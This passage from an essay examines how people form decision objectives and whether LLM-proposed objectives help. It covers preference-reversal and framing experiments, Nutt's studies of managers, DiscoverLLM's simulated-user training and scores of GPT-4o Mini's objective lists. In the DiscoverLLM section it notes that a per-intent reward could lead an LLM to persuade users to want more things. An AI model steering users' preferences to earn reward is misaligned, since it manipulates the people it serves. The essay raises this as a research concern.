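Not all mathematicians accept that ranking. Gowers, who also has a Fields Medal, declined to sign because some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means of doing so. He counts himself among those whose temperament might seem wrong by the letter's standard. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues that what counts as mathematical understanding has always changed. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher, agrees with the letter that understanding matters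 more than results but notes that universities and journals have long rewarded output. The economist Gans (2026), in *The Mathematicians are struggling*, adds that mathematicians themselves chose the Millennium Prize problems, one of which AI had just solved, and put $1 million on each.

The dispute is mostly between groups of people: companies chose to pursue famous problems, and many mathematicians reject that choice. When OpenAI released another set of solutions in October, the Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) objected that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done". A rule that people should set the goals does not specify which people. Heidari and Mohseni would give human institutions and the communities that research affects authority over research priorities, and give researchers authority over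 hypotheses and methods. Under that division, mathematicians would have a strong claim to decide how to do mathematics, but they would share decisions about its purpose with those institutions and communities.

### Goals that people take from others

People rarely set their goals alone, with or without AI. Employers give staff targets, and students learn by custom that a good summer includes an internship. The Fields medallists write that they often suggest problems to their students to develop their skills. Cohn describes lists of open problems as invitations to other mathematicians, and Maryna Viazovska won a Fields Medal for solving one he had worked on for years. If an adviser may suggest goals, it is hard to see why an LLM's suggestions should be ruled out from the start.

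Heidari and Mohseni answer a similar objection about relying on experts by pointing to accountability. A community can question human experts and hold them responsible, but it cannot sanction a current AI system in the same way. An adviser may also know the student well. These differences are good reasons to examine an LLM's suggestions more carefully than an adviser's, but not to refuse them.

Refusing help also has a drawback, because a person who must formulate a decision alone will probably keep missing whatever they left out at the start. The stakeholders in Haag and colleagues' study named far fewer objectives unaided than with a master list. Of the four arguments, only the one from learning gives people a reason to write the first draft themselves, and they can still consult an AI system afterwards. The other three support a right to refuse, a duty for the system to ask, and regular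 review of the objectives.

Most present-day defenders accept this much help, which brings them close to Keeney's advice to write one's own list before asking for suggestions. They differ from him on what a person does when she approves an objective. Keeney's method helps her find values she already has, whereas Heidari and Mohseni deny that values are fixed facts to be discovered. If they are right, the student may not have a finished set of goals to protect when she starts the chat.

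## The case that objectives are formed while deciding

When the student with two internship offers opens the chat, she may know that she wants a good summer but have no settled view on how much pay she would give up for better mentoring. If an LLM asks her, she will probably answer. Keeney would treat her answer as an imperfect report of what she already valued. Many psychologists who study decisions think people in her position often make up their minds as they answer, in which case the wording of the question would help produce the answer.

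In *The Construction of Preference*, a 1995 review of this research, Slovic thinks people often form their preferences while deciding, at least when the choice is important, complex or unfamiliar, as with jobs, homes and surgery. He compares such preferences to the third umpire's pitches in a joke about baseball. The first umpire calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third insists that they are nothing until he calls them.

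### Preference reversals

Much of the evidence comes from gambling. In a study published in 1973, Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic had players in a Las Vegas casino choose between two bets and later name the lowest price they would accept for each. Here is a typical pair, with each chip worth 25 cents.

| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 11/12, to win 12 chips | 1/12, to lose 24 chips | 11 − 2 = 9 chips |
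| Long shot | 2/12, to win 79 chips | 10/12, to lose 5 chips | 13.17 − 4.17 = 9 chips |

Players chose the two bets about equally often, but they priced the long shot higher about 88% of the time. Even among the players who had chosen the safer bet, 87% asked more for the long shot. Psychologists call this a preference reversal, because people rank the two bets differently when they choose between them than when they price them.

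The inconsistency can cost people money. Suppose a player prefers the safer bet but values it at 8 chips and the long shot at 12. Someone could sell him the long shot for 12 chips, let him swap it for the safer bet, and buy that back for 8. He would be 4 chips poorer with no bet to play. Lichtenstein and Slovic showed that they could repeatedly take money this way from people who stuck to the pattern.

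People who set a price seem to start from the amount they could win and adjust it imprecisely for the odds, whereas people who choose focus more on the odds. In a later experiment, researchers replaced the cash prizes with things that are harder to price, such as a week's cinema pass or a dinner for two, and reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit these findings in 1979. They paid people for careful answers, let them say they were indifferent, and had economists run the sessions in case psychologists made participants behave oddly. The reversals persisted. Other researchers eventually eliminated the reversals in markets where people made the same kind of trade repeatedly, got feedback and paid heavily for being inconsistent. So people can learn consistent preferences, but someone choosing a first internship or a cancer treatment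 rarely gets such practice.

Reversals also occur in decisions about public policy. Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic asked people to choose between two road safety programmes, and 67% chose the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other groups saw the same programmes with one number missing and filled it in to make the two equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. The two questions would therefore give an analyst very different weights for lives and cost in an additive value model.

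But these experiments test how people trade one objective against another. The gamblers clearly wanted to win money, and the people comparing road programmes clearly wanted to save both lives and money. The reversals are strong evidence that people construct the weights they give their objectives, but much weaker evidence that they construct the objectives themselves.

### From weights to objectives

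The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff's 1991 paper, "Value elicitation: Is there anything in there?", allows that people have some values before they are asked. On the view he called the philosophy of basic values, as Schwarz (1994) summarizes it, people have well-defined values only for a few familiar and important topics, and usually have to construct their preferences when someone asks. *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 2012) likewise describes people as building specific preferences from more basic values.

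The student may have valued independence for years without applying it to a summer job. She may form the objective of paying her own rent if the chat turns to money, or of running a project without close supervision if it turns to the work. Both objectives come from the value she places on independence, but they may favour different internships.

People can also adjust their objectives to suit an option they already like. One way people make a hard choice easier, according to Slovic, is to bring in a new consideration that favours one alternative. A student leaning towards internship A might decide that the firm's reputation matters to her because A has the better one. If she then asked an LLM what else to consider, its list could give her the extra reason she was looking for.

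The design theorist Horst Rittel and the planner Melvin Webber made a related argument about public policy. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), they called some problems "wicked", partly because nobody can state them fully before thinking about solutions. Poverty is one of their examples, because each proposed solution changes how the problem is stated. A planner who considers creating jobs will see poverty as a problem of the economy, while one who considers training will see it as a lack of skills and will have to ask what is wrong with the schools.

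Rittel and Webber were writing about problems on which whole communities disagree. One person's choice of internship is much simpler, but she too may learn what she wants by considering the alternatives. Asking a firm about a place on another team could make her realize that she cares more about the team than the firm. If Rittel and Webber are right, people cannot follow Keeney's advice to put values first for some decisions, because they need to see some options before they can say what they value.

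### Why no helper is neutral

If people construct their preferences as they answer questions, whoever asks the questions helps construct them. Slovic describes how the philosopher Douglas MacLean applied this idea to medicine. Doctors had begun to give patients information and leave the decision mainly to them, partly to avoid imposing treatment. MacLean argued that doctors still influence patients' preferences, because they describe the options and ask the questions. He wanted doctors to accept that they were helping to construct preferences and to do so consciously, without dominating the patient.

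The same argument applies to an LLM that proposes objectives, and it is a problem for both of the other views. When the student ticks an objective on a master list, she may have formed it while reading, so the tick cannot prove that she held it all along. She also cannot protect a finished set of goals by refusing help, because a blank page affects what she comes up with too. Still, an LLM that asks what she would regret in September supplies less of the answer than one that tells her to value mentoring.

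### Standards for the process

If people have no finished preference yet, an analyst can't judge help by how accurately it measures one, and needs another standard. Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, compare the analyst's work to architecture rather than archaeology and propose a "building code", a set of guidelines to prevent faults in how people construct preferences. One such fault, in a passage Bond and colleagues quote, is using "objectives that would not be most critical to them upon reflection".

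Payne and his co-authors also want the code to depend on what the answers are for. A shop predicting sales needs to know the preferences people form in a hurry at the shelf. Someone designing a policy, or making a decision of their own, has more use for preferences formed after careful thought.

Slovic wants the process to be "transparent, logical, and free of arbitrariness", and MacLean, advising doctors, adds that it should be free of domination. Slovic also suggests that patients and doctors weigh alternative reasons until the patient has a rationale for acting.

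In *Valuing Environmental Resources*, Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic discussed the surveys economists use to put a money value on wetlands or cleaner water. They thought a single question about money was too hard for people to answer, and recommended breaking the value into parts first.

| Standard | What the LLM would do |
|---|---|
| Transparent | Mark which objectives came from her own words and which it added |
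| Logical | Point out conflicts, such as ranking mentoring above pay but giving it up for a small raise |
| Free of arbitrariness | Repeat the exercise with the objectives in a new order and wording, and check whether she keeps the same ones |
| Built from parts | Ask about pay, mentoring and location separately before asking how good an offer is overall |
| Free of domination | Include objectives that favour each internship, and let her strike or rewrite any of them |
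| Backed by reasons | Ask why she is keeping an objective, and what would count against it |
| Suited to the purpose | Encourage her to reflect, since she is making a decision and not just predicting what she will pick |

A bare list of objectives, like GPT-4o Mini's for building evacuation, meets few of these standards, even if the objectives are sensible. An LLM could meet most of them by asking more questions, though this would make the conversation longer. Molinaro and colleagues make a related suggestion that developers evaluating AI systems count it as a possible success when a person finds a more important goal, even if that person then completes fewer tasks.

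Good standards for the process may still allow more than one answer. Two careful conversations could leave the student with different objectives, and Slovic accepts that different justifications can be equally legitimate if people have thought them through. But if one conversation led her to an internship she enjoyed and the other to one she hated, she would not regard the conversations as equally good just because both met the standards. She would have to judge the process partly by its results, and for that she would need some values that outlast the conversation.

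### DiscoverLLM

In *DiscoverLLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to train LLMs for people who don't yet know what they want. In one example, a user asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson, finds the draft wrong and requests a "unique tone", but can't answer when the LLM asks which tone. After reading one draft that is too emotional and another that is too distant, the user realizes that the essay should be restrained but still revealing.

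Training an LLM to help with this requires a signal of the user's progress, which nobody can observe directly. Kim and colleagues therefore used another LLM to play the user and gave it a hidden tree of intents, meaning requirements for the finished piece. They made each tree by having an LLM list the specific features of an existing story, article or drawing and then generalize them step by step. A tree might run from "includes an animal" to "includes a pet" to "includes a cat".

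The simulated user starts with only the general intents and cannot mention the others. A user who has got as far as "pet" cannot answer "What type of pet?", but will discover "cat" if the LLM suggests a cat or writes about one. Near misses also count a little, so seeing several wrong animals can eventually lead the user to the right one. The LLM then receives a reward for each reply:

R = N − min(λ · max(0, T − τ), 1)

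N is the number of intents that the reply helps the user discover, T is the length of the reply in tokens (short pieces of text), τ is the length allowed without a penalty, and λ sets how quickly the penalty grows. A reply that uncovers two intents but loses 0.4 for its length scores 1.6. The penalty never exceeds 1, so a very long reply that uncovers two intents still scores higher than a short one that uncovers none.

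Kim and colleagues trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They first trained the models to imitate the highest-scoring replies from simulated conversations, then trained them on pairs of better and worse replies. They also trained one version of Qwen directly on the reward. They tested several versions on 100 new simulated users for each kind of task, with five turns per conversation. The table compares the best trained version with the best alternative, which was usually the original model, with or without instructions to help users discover their intents. Each score is the percentage of intents discovered, excluding those that every model or no model uncovered.

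| Task | Llama: best alternative | Llama: DiscoverLLM | Qwen: best alternative | Qwen: DiscoverLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 38.2 | 42.4 | 39.0 | 45.2 |
| Technical writing | 49.1 | 49.0 | 41.3 | 48.2 |
| Drawing | 45.6 | 51.6 | 47.0 | 48.9 |

The training helped in five of the six comparisons and often shortened the conversations. Another model, which had learned mainly to ask clarifying questions, did worse than the original Llama on all three tasks. But Kim and colleagues designed their simulated users to be unable to answer many such questions, so this result is weak evidence about real people.

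They also had 75 people write a story, poem or personal essay with one of three versions of Qwen. With DiscoverLLM, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the original model and 72% for the original with instructions. With about 25 people in each group, the difference between 84% and 80% is one person. But the DiscoverLLM group reached high satisfaction earlier in the conversation. Some participants thought DiscoverLLM had anticipated what they wanted, while others found its options overwhelming or "a bit standardised".

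DiscoverLLM is closer to Keeney's view than its purpose suggests, because each simulated user starts with a finished tree of intents that the LLM can only uncover. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this and note that real users may construct their intents entirely through the conversation, which would give the LLM more influence over them. With such users, rewarding an LLM for each new intent could encourage it to persuade people to want more things, because the reward would be the same whether a person had discovered an intent or merely adopted a suggestion.

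### Finding or forming

People don't seem to construct their objectives entirely from whatever they are shown. If they did, they should accept any plausible suggestion, but Bond and colleagues' students gave low ratings to a bogus objective. About a week after seeing the list, the executive MBA students also still valued the objectives they had missed, so ticking them was not just a passing reaction to the list.

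These results count against an extreme version of the view, which Fischhoff does not hold. If people build objectives from basic values, they will still reject suggestions that don't fit those values. Recognizing an objective on a list can also be a way of constructing it. A student might read "good networking contacts", connect it with her wish for a secure career and only then start to care about it. A week later she may still rank it highly, because she now has a reason to want it. The delay therefore rules out a fleeting preference, but not a lasting one that she formed while reading the list.

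Carlson and Bond (2006) proposed showing people a list before they choose, to reduce the effect of context on their preferences. Even if such lists make preferences more stable, that would not show whether people form their objectives while deciding or already have them. A list could work by reminding people of what they already value, or by giving everyone the same material to build their preferences from.

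An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations by using a record of what people cared about before they saw any list. Researchers could collect students' old job diaries and the questions they had asked in past interviews, and note who had shown an interest in, say, mentoring. Then they would randomly give half the students a list that includes mentoring and the other half a list with an equally plausible objective in its place. Some weeks later, all the students would choose between internships whose descriptions mention mentoring, without seeing a list.

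If the list only helps students find objectives they already have, it should lead them to give mentoring more weight mainly if they had shown an interest in it before. If it helps them form new objectives, students with no earlier sign of interest should also give mentoring more weight. The records would miss some interests, so the researchers would need several kinds of record and a large sample. This comparison isn't possible with Bond and colleagues' studies, because everyone in a given study saw the same master list.

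A similar test could use a writing assistant like DiscoverLLM. Researchers could randomly assign people who ask for a "unique tone" to an assistant that offers mostly restrained drafts or one that offers mostly emotional drafts, and later show everyone essays of both kinds. If people had a hidden preference all along, many in each group should prefer the kind their assistant rarely offered. If each group mostly preferred the kind it had worked on and would not willingly swap, the assistants probably helped form the preference.

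## How much of a decision its formulation settles

Whether people find their objectives or form them, help with formulation is useful only if the formulation affects what they choose. Keeney thinks formulation influences a decision more than the later steps do. He could mean that the formulation limits how good the choice can be, since nobody can pick an alternative they never thought of. He could also mean that later checks don't catch mistakes in the formulation, or that differences in formulation explain more of how decisions turn out than differences in evaluation or implementation do.

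Each of these claims could be true without the others. For example, a poor formulation might rule out the best alternative and still be easy to spot, and a mistake that nobody spots might do little harm.

### Four versions of the student's table

The student's table put internship B ahead of A by 0.69 to 0.66, with weights of 0.4 for pay, 0.3 for résumé value and 0.3 for learning whether the field suits her. Suppose instead that an LLM had rephrased her question as which offer would help her career more, and that she had never listed the third objective. When the two remaining weights are divided by 0.7 so that they add up to 1, A leads by 0.86 to 0.60.

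Adding items can also change the winner. With equal weights on the original three objectives, B wins by 0.70 to 0.63. Suppose she replaces résumé value with "enhance my résumé", "work at a respected firm" and "land a prestigious internship", and each offer gets its old résumé score on all three. If she then weights all five items equally, A wins by 0.70 to 0.66, because the three near-copies carry 60% of the weight. Dividing résumé value's original weight of 0.3 among them would leave each offer's original total unchanged. AI-written lists can also have this fault of including near-copies.

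Her list also affects which alternatives she thinks of. Because she wrote down that she wants to learn whether the field suits her, she might ask one of the firms for a rotation between departments. Suppose the rotation scores 0.6 on pay, 0.6 on résumé value and 1.0 on learning about the field. With her original weights, its total is 0.72, which is higher than either offer's.

| Objectives and weights | A | B | Rotation | Best |
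|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original three, weighted 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.72 | Rotation |
| Pay and résumé value only | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.60 | A |
| Original three, equal weights | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.73 | Rotation |
| Five items, three of them about the résumé, equal weights | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.68 | A |

The internships are the same in every row. Without the objective about learning, the student would turn down the rotation even if a firm offered it unprompted.

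### When an omission reverses the choice

The additive value model gives an exact condition for when leaving out an objective changes the winner. Suppose A leads B on the objectives that a person has listed. Using the weights from a complete list, A's lead is

L = Σ wᵢ [vᵢ(A) − vᵢ(B)], summed over the listed objectives.

B's lead on the objectives that the person left out is

G = Σ wⱼ [vⱼ(B) − vⱼ(A)], summed over the omitted objectives.

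The true difference between the two options is then V(B) − V(A) = G − L, so the omission reverses the choice whenever G > L > 0. Rescaling the listed weights cannot change the sign of A's lead, because it multiplies that lead by a positive number.

For the student, L is 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.18, and G is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. An omitted objective matters to the choice only if it favours the trailing option by enough to overcome the other option's lead on the remaining objectives. If pay and résumé value keep their relative weights, B is the better offer only if learning about the field has a weight of more than about 0.27.

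The same equation shows that the student loses 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 by mistakenly taking A instead of B, or 0.06 if she could have had the rotation. With a fixed set of options, the loss cannot exceed the combined weight of the omitted objectives, so it is small if one minor objective is missing but can be large if several major ones are.

### When omissions cost little

Bond and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that omitting objectives, as their students did, would lead to worse decisions. They think this is an obvious implication, given how widely people believe that considering objectives helps. They suggest testing it by giving people a hypothetical decision, helping some of them list objectives, and checking whether those people break fewer rules of consistent choice.

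The damage could be smaller than the omission rates suggest. Suppose someone's listed objectives account for half of the variation in value between options, the objectives they omit account for the other half, and the differences between options are normally distributed. The result then depends on ρ, the correlation between how options do on the listed objectives and on the omitted ones. A person who compares two random options on the listed objectives alone will pick the worse one with probability arccos(ρ)/360°. On average, they still get √((1+ρ)/2) of the improvement over a coin toss that a complete list would give them.

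| Correlation between listed and omitted objectives | Chance of picking the worse option | Share of the possible improvement kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 87% |
| 0 | 25% | 71% |
| −0.5 | 33% | 50% |

If options that are good on one objective tend to be good on the others, a person can ignore half of the objectives and still usually choose well. Many of the mistakes will be between options that are close in overall value. Equal weights can work well for much the same reason. An option that leads on most objectives will usually stay ahead when some weight moves from one to another.

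Some of the omissions in Bond and colleagues' studies were probably harmless, because entries on their master lists overlapped. A student who thought of "prestige" but left out "working at a respected company" would lose little, since the same firms would do well on both.

But people rarely struggle to choose between two random options. They tend to discard any option that is worse in every respect, and choosing among the rest usually means giving up one advantage for another, as with A and B. Among such options the correlation may well be negative, so omissions are riskier in the choices that people find hard. The calculation also assumes the options are fixed, so it leaves out the loss from never thinking of the rotation.

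### Alternatives that nobody considers

Adding an alternative to a list can never make the best one on it worse. A formulation therefore limits the choice as a matter of logic, and how much this matters in practice depends on how good the missing alternatives are.

In *Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives*, Siebert and Keeney (2015) ran five studies of important personal decisions to examine how well people create alternatives and which prompts help. As their title indicates, they favour objectives as prompts. However, "more" and "better" do not always go together. The employees Selart and Johansen studied produced fewer but more innovative ideas when they worked from objectives.

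In *Surprising but true* (1999), Paul Nutt, a management scientist at Ohio State University, analysed 356 decisions by managers in medium-sized and large organizations in the United States and Canada, on matters such as new products, equipment and staffing. For each decision, he interviewed the person responsible and another participant separately, and revised a written account until they agreed on it. His main measure of success was whether the organization put the decision to use, and he checked again two years later. Managers developed more than one option in fewer than 20% of the decisions. When they did, 70% of the decisions succeeded, compared with 56% when they did not.

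Two of Nutt's cases show how a starting point can widen or narrow the search. When an insurer rejected a hospital's proposed charges and said the hospital was overstaffed, the chief executive set a cost-cutting target and let each department work out how to meet it. The hospital then negotiated its rates successfully. In the other case, an air conditioner maker accepted an outside company's idea for a solar heat pump and spent eight years trying to build one of its parts, a heat wheel, but never found a suitable material. According to Nutt, the managers did not ask broader questions, such as how to increase sales or which product would complement their existing business.

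The heat pump began as an idea that someone had brought to the company, and nobody there was prepared to challenge it once the chief executive had accepted it. *Framing Strategic Decisions*, Nutt's earlier analysis of 352 decisions, similarly associates lower success with claims and directions that inadvertently limited the search. The two sets of decisions are nearly the same size and may overlap heavily, so the earlier analysis may not be independent support. Bond and colleagues also cite work by Nutt in which organizations often used too few criteria and decided better with a wider set.

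### Choices that change with the wording

A formulation can change a choice even when the objectives, alternatives and facts stay the same. In the best-known demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman (*The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, 1981) asked students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people if nothing were done. In one group of 152, 72% chose a programme that would save 200 people over one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody.

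Another group of 155 saw the same choice described in terms of deaths. With one programme 400 people would die, and with the other there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose the certain programme. If the two groups were alike, at least half of the students would have answered differently under the other wording. Tversky and Kahneman explain that people tend to avoid risks when they think about gains and to take them when they think about losses. They also found the reversal among university faculty and physicians.

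The way a question divides up a decision can matter too. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 students to look at two decisions together and then make a choice in each:

- a sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance to gain $1,000
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance to lose $1,000

Of these students, 73% took the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance to win $240 and a 75% chance to lose $760. The opposite pair, which only 3% chose, gives a 25% chance to win $250 and a 75% chance to lose $750, so it is $10 better either way. When another 86 students saw the two combinations already added up, all of them chose the better one. A student who chooses an internship first and a place to live afterwards could make the same kind of mistake, since the best combination may include neither her favourite job nor her favourite flat.

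Dividing a gamble into stages had a similar effect. In one version, players had a 75% chance of winning nothing and a 25% chance of reaching a second stage, where they could have either $30 for certain or an 80% chance of $45. They had to choose before the first stage, and 74% took the $30. In another version, Tversky and Kahneman combined the stages and offered a 25% chance of $30 or a 20% chance of $45. The odds and prizes were the same overall, but only 42% chose the $30. The staged version made the $30 look certain, although players had only a 25% chance of getting it.

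These are strong results about wording and scope, but the students were given every outcome and probability. None of the experiments compared the effect of a formulation with the effect of a poor evaluation. They also provide little evidence about how long a mistake lasts once people start to see its results.

### Mistakes that later checks miss

In 1974 the management scholars Ian Mitroff and Tom Featheringham wrote about the "error of the third kind", or solving the wrong problem. The name extends two terms from statistics, where an error of the first kind is finding an effect that does not exist and an error of the second kind is missing one that does. Someone with good data and correct arithmetic can avoid both and still answer a question that does not matter.

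Nutt gives an example from the Ohio Department of Claims, where appeals over social security benefits were piling up. The director and his staff treated the backlog as a processing problem, so they grouped similar claims and handled them in bulk. They did not ask why claims were increasing. By the time claims took a year to process, the director had stumbled on the reason, a loophole in the law that had accidentally made it easier to qualify. The legislature closed it once he pointed it out.

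Careful evaluation can even make such an error look safer. Analysts often test a result by changing the weights to see whether another option wins. If the student tried this with only pay and résumé value on her list, A would win whatever weights she chose, because it scores higher on both, and she would become more confident in the worse offer. If she ran the same test with all three objectives, she would see that the choice is close.

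People might still notice that something is missing from a list. In a 1978 study, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested this with a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the things that can go wrong into categories. They asked college students why a car might fail to start (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980, *Facts vs. Fears*). One group of 93 saw six main causes, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh category for all other problems. They estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged in each category. Two smaller groups saw diagrams with three of the six causes missing. In the instructions, the researchers warned everyone that the diagram probably did not cover all the possibilities.

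If people had noticed what was missing from the diagram, they would have moved those failures to "all other problems". The researchers used the answers of people who saw the full diagram to work out how large that category should have been. They repeated part of the study with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

| Group | Causes missing from the diagram | "All other problems": expected share | "All other problems": actual share |
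|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel system, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

People mostly gave larger shares to the causes they could see and didn't enlarge the last category enough. In a second experiment, people with a shortened diagram also thought a car was less likely to fail to start.

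Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to missing causes as lay people, but the mechanics did a little better than that suggests. With the same three causes missing, the students moved about 16% of the missing failures to the last category and the mechanics moved about 41%, although the groups of mechanics were small. A later experiment in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about a subject were less biased but still did not adjust fully.

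One explanation is that listed causes come to mind more easily than missing ones. Another is that the categories are vague, so someone might count a missing cause under a listed one. Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested both explanations in *Where Is the Fault in Fault Trees?* They concluded that ease of recall is a broad threat to such estimates and that vague categories can add to it.

The participants were estimating the frequencies of causes in a fault tree rather than deciding what they wanted, but the task resembles reading a list of objectives that ends with a line for anything else. The experiments suggest that such a line will not be enough to make people notice large gaps, even if they know the subject well. People therefore have reason to distrust the feeling that a tidy list is complete.

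Results can reveal problems that a review of the list misses, and the Ohio director did eventually find the loophole. People can also change a question before they commit to an answer. Some of Nutt's managers did this when they bought a system from outside. They asked vendors for proposals, learned from these what was available and what they needed, and then wrote a new request. Managers searched repeatedly like this in only nine of the decisions, but all nine were still in full use after two years, compared with 51% of the decisions where managers searched once.

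Nine decisions are too few to estimate the size of the benefit, and these managers may have been unusually careful in other ways. Still, their success suggests that a first formulation need not be final. But Nutt also found that managers who started from a ready-made idea seldom went beyond it. They kept modifying the idea to make it work, and had trouble abandoning it because they had spent money on it and feared admitting failure. The damage from a bad formulation therefore depends partly on how soon its results appear and how hard it is to change course.

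### Formulation compared with later steps

A study has to measure both formulation and later steps to show that formulation explains more of the outcome. To measure both, Nutt sorted the decisions by how managers set a direction and how they put the result into practice. A colleague who repeated the sorting agreed with him 90% of the time.

Managers set a direction by adopting a ready-made idea, analysing a problem, setting an objective or using what Nutt calls intervention. In an intervention, a manager shows those involved that comparable organizations perform better, explains why change is needed and suggests ways to improve. To implement a decision, managers issued an edict, tried to persuade people, let those affected take part or intervened again.

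| Step | Tactic | Share of decisions | In full use after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a direction | Ready-made idea | 37% | 42% |
| Setting a direction | Problem analysis | 26% | 44% |
| Setting a direction | Objective | 30% | 58% |
| Setting a direction | Intervention | 7% | 92% |
| Implementation | Edict | 40% | 35% |
| Implementation | Persuasion | Nearly 40% | 47% |
| Implementation | Participation | 18% | 73% |
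| Implementation | Intervention | 7% | 92% |

Setting a direction with objectives worked better than using ready-made ideas or problem analysis, as Keeney would expect. But how managers implemented a decision made at least as much difference as how they set its direction. The gap between the best and worst tactics was 57 percentage points for implementation and 50 for setting a direction.

Including intervention probably exaggerates the importance of both setting a direction and implementation. Its figures are identical for the two steps, and Nutt describes managers who intervened at the start and then again, so the two rows appear to cover the same decisions. The effects of the two interventions therefore can't be separated using these figures. If intervention is excluded, the gap shrinks to 16 points for setting a direction but only to 38 for implementation.

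However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of either step. Managers chose their own tactics, so those who set objectives may have had easier decisions, more time or better staff. The steps also overlap. One firm asked all its accountants what they needed before it bought a financial analysis package. Nutt counts this as participation, but asking people what they need is also a way to formulate a decision.

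Nutt's measure of success also favours implementation. A merger counted as a success if the companies completed it, whether or not merging was a good idea, and a new computer system counted as a failure if staff kept using the old one. Getting people to cooperate therefore matters a great deal on this measure. Nutt reports that decisions that were used more fully also tended to get higher ratings for value, so use is some evidence of a good decision, but an organization can fully carry out a solution to the wrong problem.

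Nutt's figures are therefore slight evidence against the claim that formulation explains more of the outcome than later steps do. They apply to organizations, where a decision can fail because other people resist it. The student has nobody to persuade once she accepts an offer, so formulation might account for a larger share of how her summer turns out, but no comparable study of personal decisions supports that.

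The stronger reasons for taking care over a formulation are that it always limits what people can choose, though it may leave them many options, and that its mistakes can be hard to notice. The experiments on gambles and fault trees show that people can miss a serious flaw even while looking straight at the relevant information. For the student, the risk is greatest if an LLM's list leaves out an objective that one offer advances and another sets back, because nothing in her comparison of pay and résumé value would prompt her to look for it.

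## How good the objectives proposed by AI are

Simon and Siebert provide the most direct evidence on whether AI-written lists have such gaps. They took six sets of objectives from papers in the journal *Decision Analysis*, on subjects from evacuating buildings to developing drugs, and had GPT-4o Mini write objectives for the same decisions. The published sets made good benchmarks because each paper explains how experienced analysts arrived at the objectives and argues that they suit the decision. They left out personal decisions because people want different things from them, so no single list could serve as the standard.

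### Scores against expert sets

For each decision, Simon and Siebert tried two prompts. In the simple one, they asked in a single sentence for objectives, as a layperson might, and told the model to begin each with "maximize" or "minimize". In the detailed one, they added definitions of Keeney's nine properties of a good set of objectives and asked for fundamental objectives rather than means objectives.

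The two researchers separately rated all 12 AI-written sets on each property, from 1 (strongly disagree that the set has it) to 7 (strongly agree). Their ratings were very similar, with a rank correlation of 0.93. After settling the differences, they asked at least one author of each original paper to review the scores, and these reviewers suggested only a few changes. One said that the objectives missing from a set were relatively unimportant, so Simon and Siebert raised its completeness scores.

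| Property | Median score | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| Understandable | 6.25 | 5 to 6.5 |
| Controllable | 5 | 4 to 5.5 |
| Measurable | 5 | 3.5 to 6 |
| Operational | 5 | 3 to 6 |
| Essential | 3 | 2 to 4 |
| Nonredundant | 3 | 2 to 4 |
| Complete | 2.75 | 1.5 to 6 |
| Decomposable | 2.75 | 1 to 3.5 |
| Concise | 2 | 1 to 3 |

Most of the objectives GPT-4o Mini wrote made sense individually, but they did not form good sets. For evacuating large buildings, both prompts produced lists of 20 ungrouped objectives, and each list scored 1.5 for completeness. Neither list covered the risk to rescuers, the effect on friends and relatives, or the disruption to the building's operations. A tower owner using either list to compare a plan that sends firefighters up the stairs with one that installs special lifts would have no objective that counted the danger to firefighters against the first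 plan.

Keeney thought these two lists were better than most individuals could create but unfit for evaluating alternatives. The benchmark was demanding because it came from his workshop of specialists, and one person working alone would probably miss more than they did. But Simon and Siebert did not score any lists by individuals, so Keeney's comparison is an expert's judgement rather than a measurement.

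The other lists had gaps too. Both lists for automated driving left out speed and comfort, and both for drug development left out the economic cost to society. The lists for energy decisions in a defence department were the most complete, scoring 6 and 5.5. Simon and Siebert suggest this is because the published objectives came from public documents that may have been in the model's training data. If so, an LLM will probably leave fewer gaps for a common decision, such as choosing an internship, than for an unusual one.

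### Why means objectives spoil a set

Many of the low scores came from means objectives. For automated driving, GPT-4o Mini proposed minimizing response time, which matters because a quicker response makes the car safer. Scoring cars on both response time and safety would count the same benefit twice, as with sales and profit. The two are also hard to judge separately, because the value of a quicker response depends on how often the car encounters hazards. Careful weighting therefore cannot fully fix a set of objectives that includes both.

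Asking for fundamental objectives made little difference. The detailed prompt raised only 15 of the 54 scores, ten of them by half a point, and lowered six.

How much this matters depends on what the list is for. If the student only wants reminders, a means objective such as "maximize networking opportunities" does little harm and may lead her to a fundamental one. She can delete means objectives and near-duplicates before she scores the offers, but the fault-tree experiments suggest that she may not notice a missing objective. For a list of reminders, the low completeness scores are therefore more worrying than the low scores for redundancy and conciseness.

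### Better prompts and expert criticism

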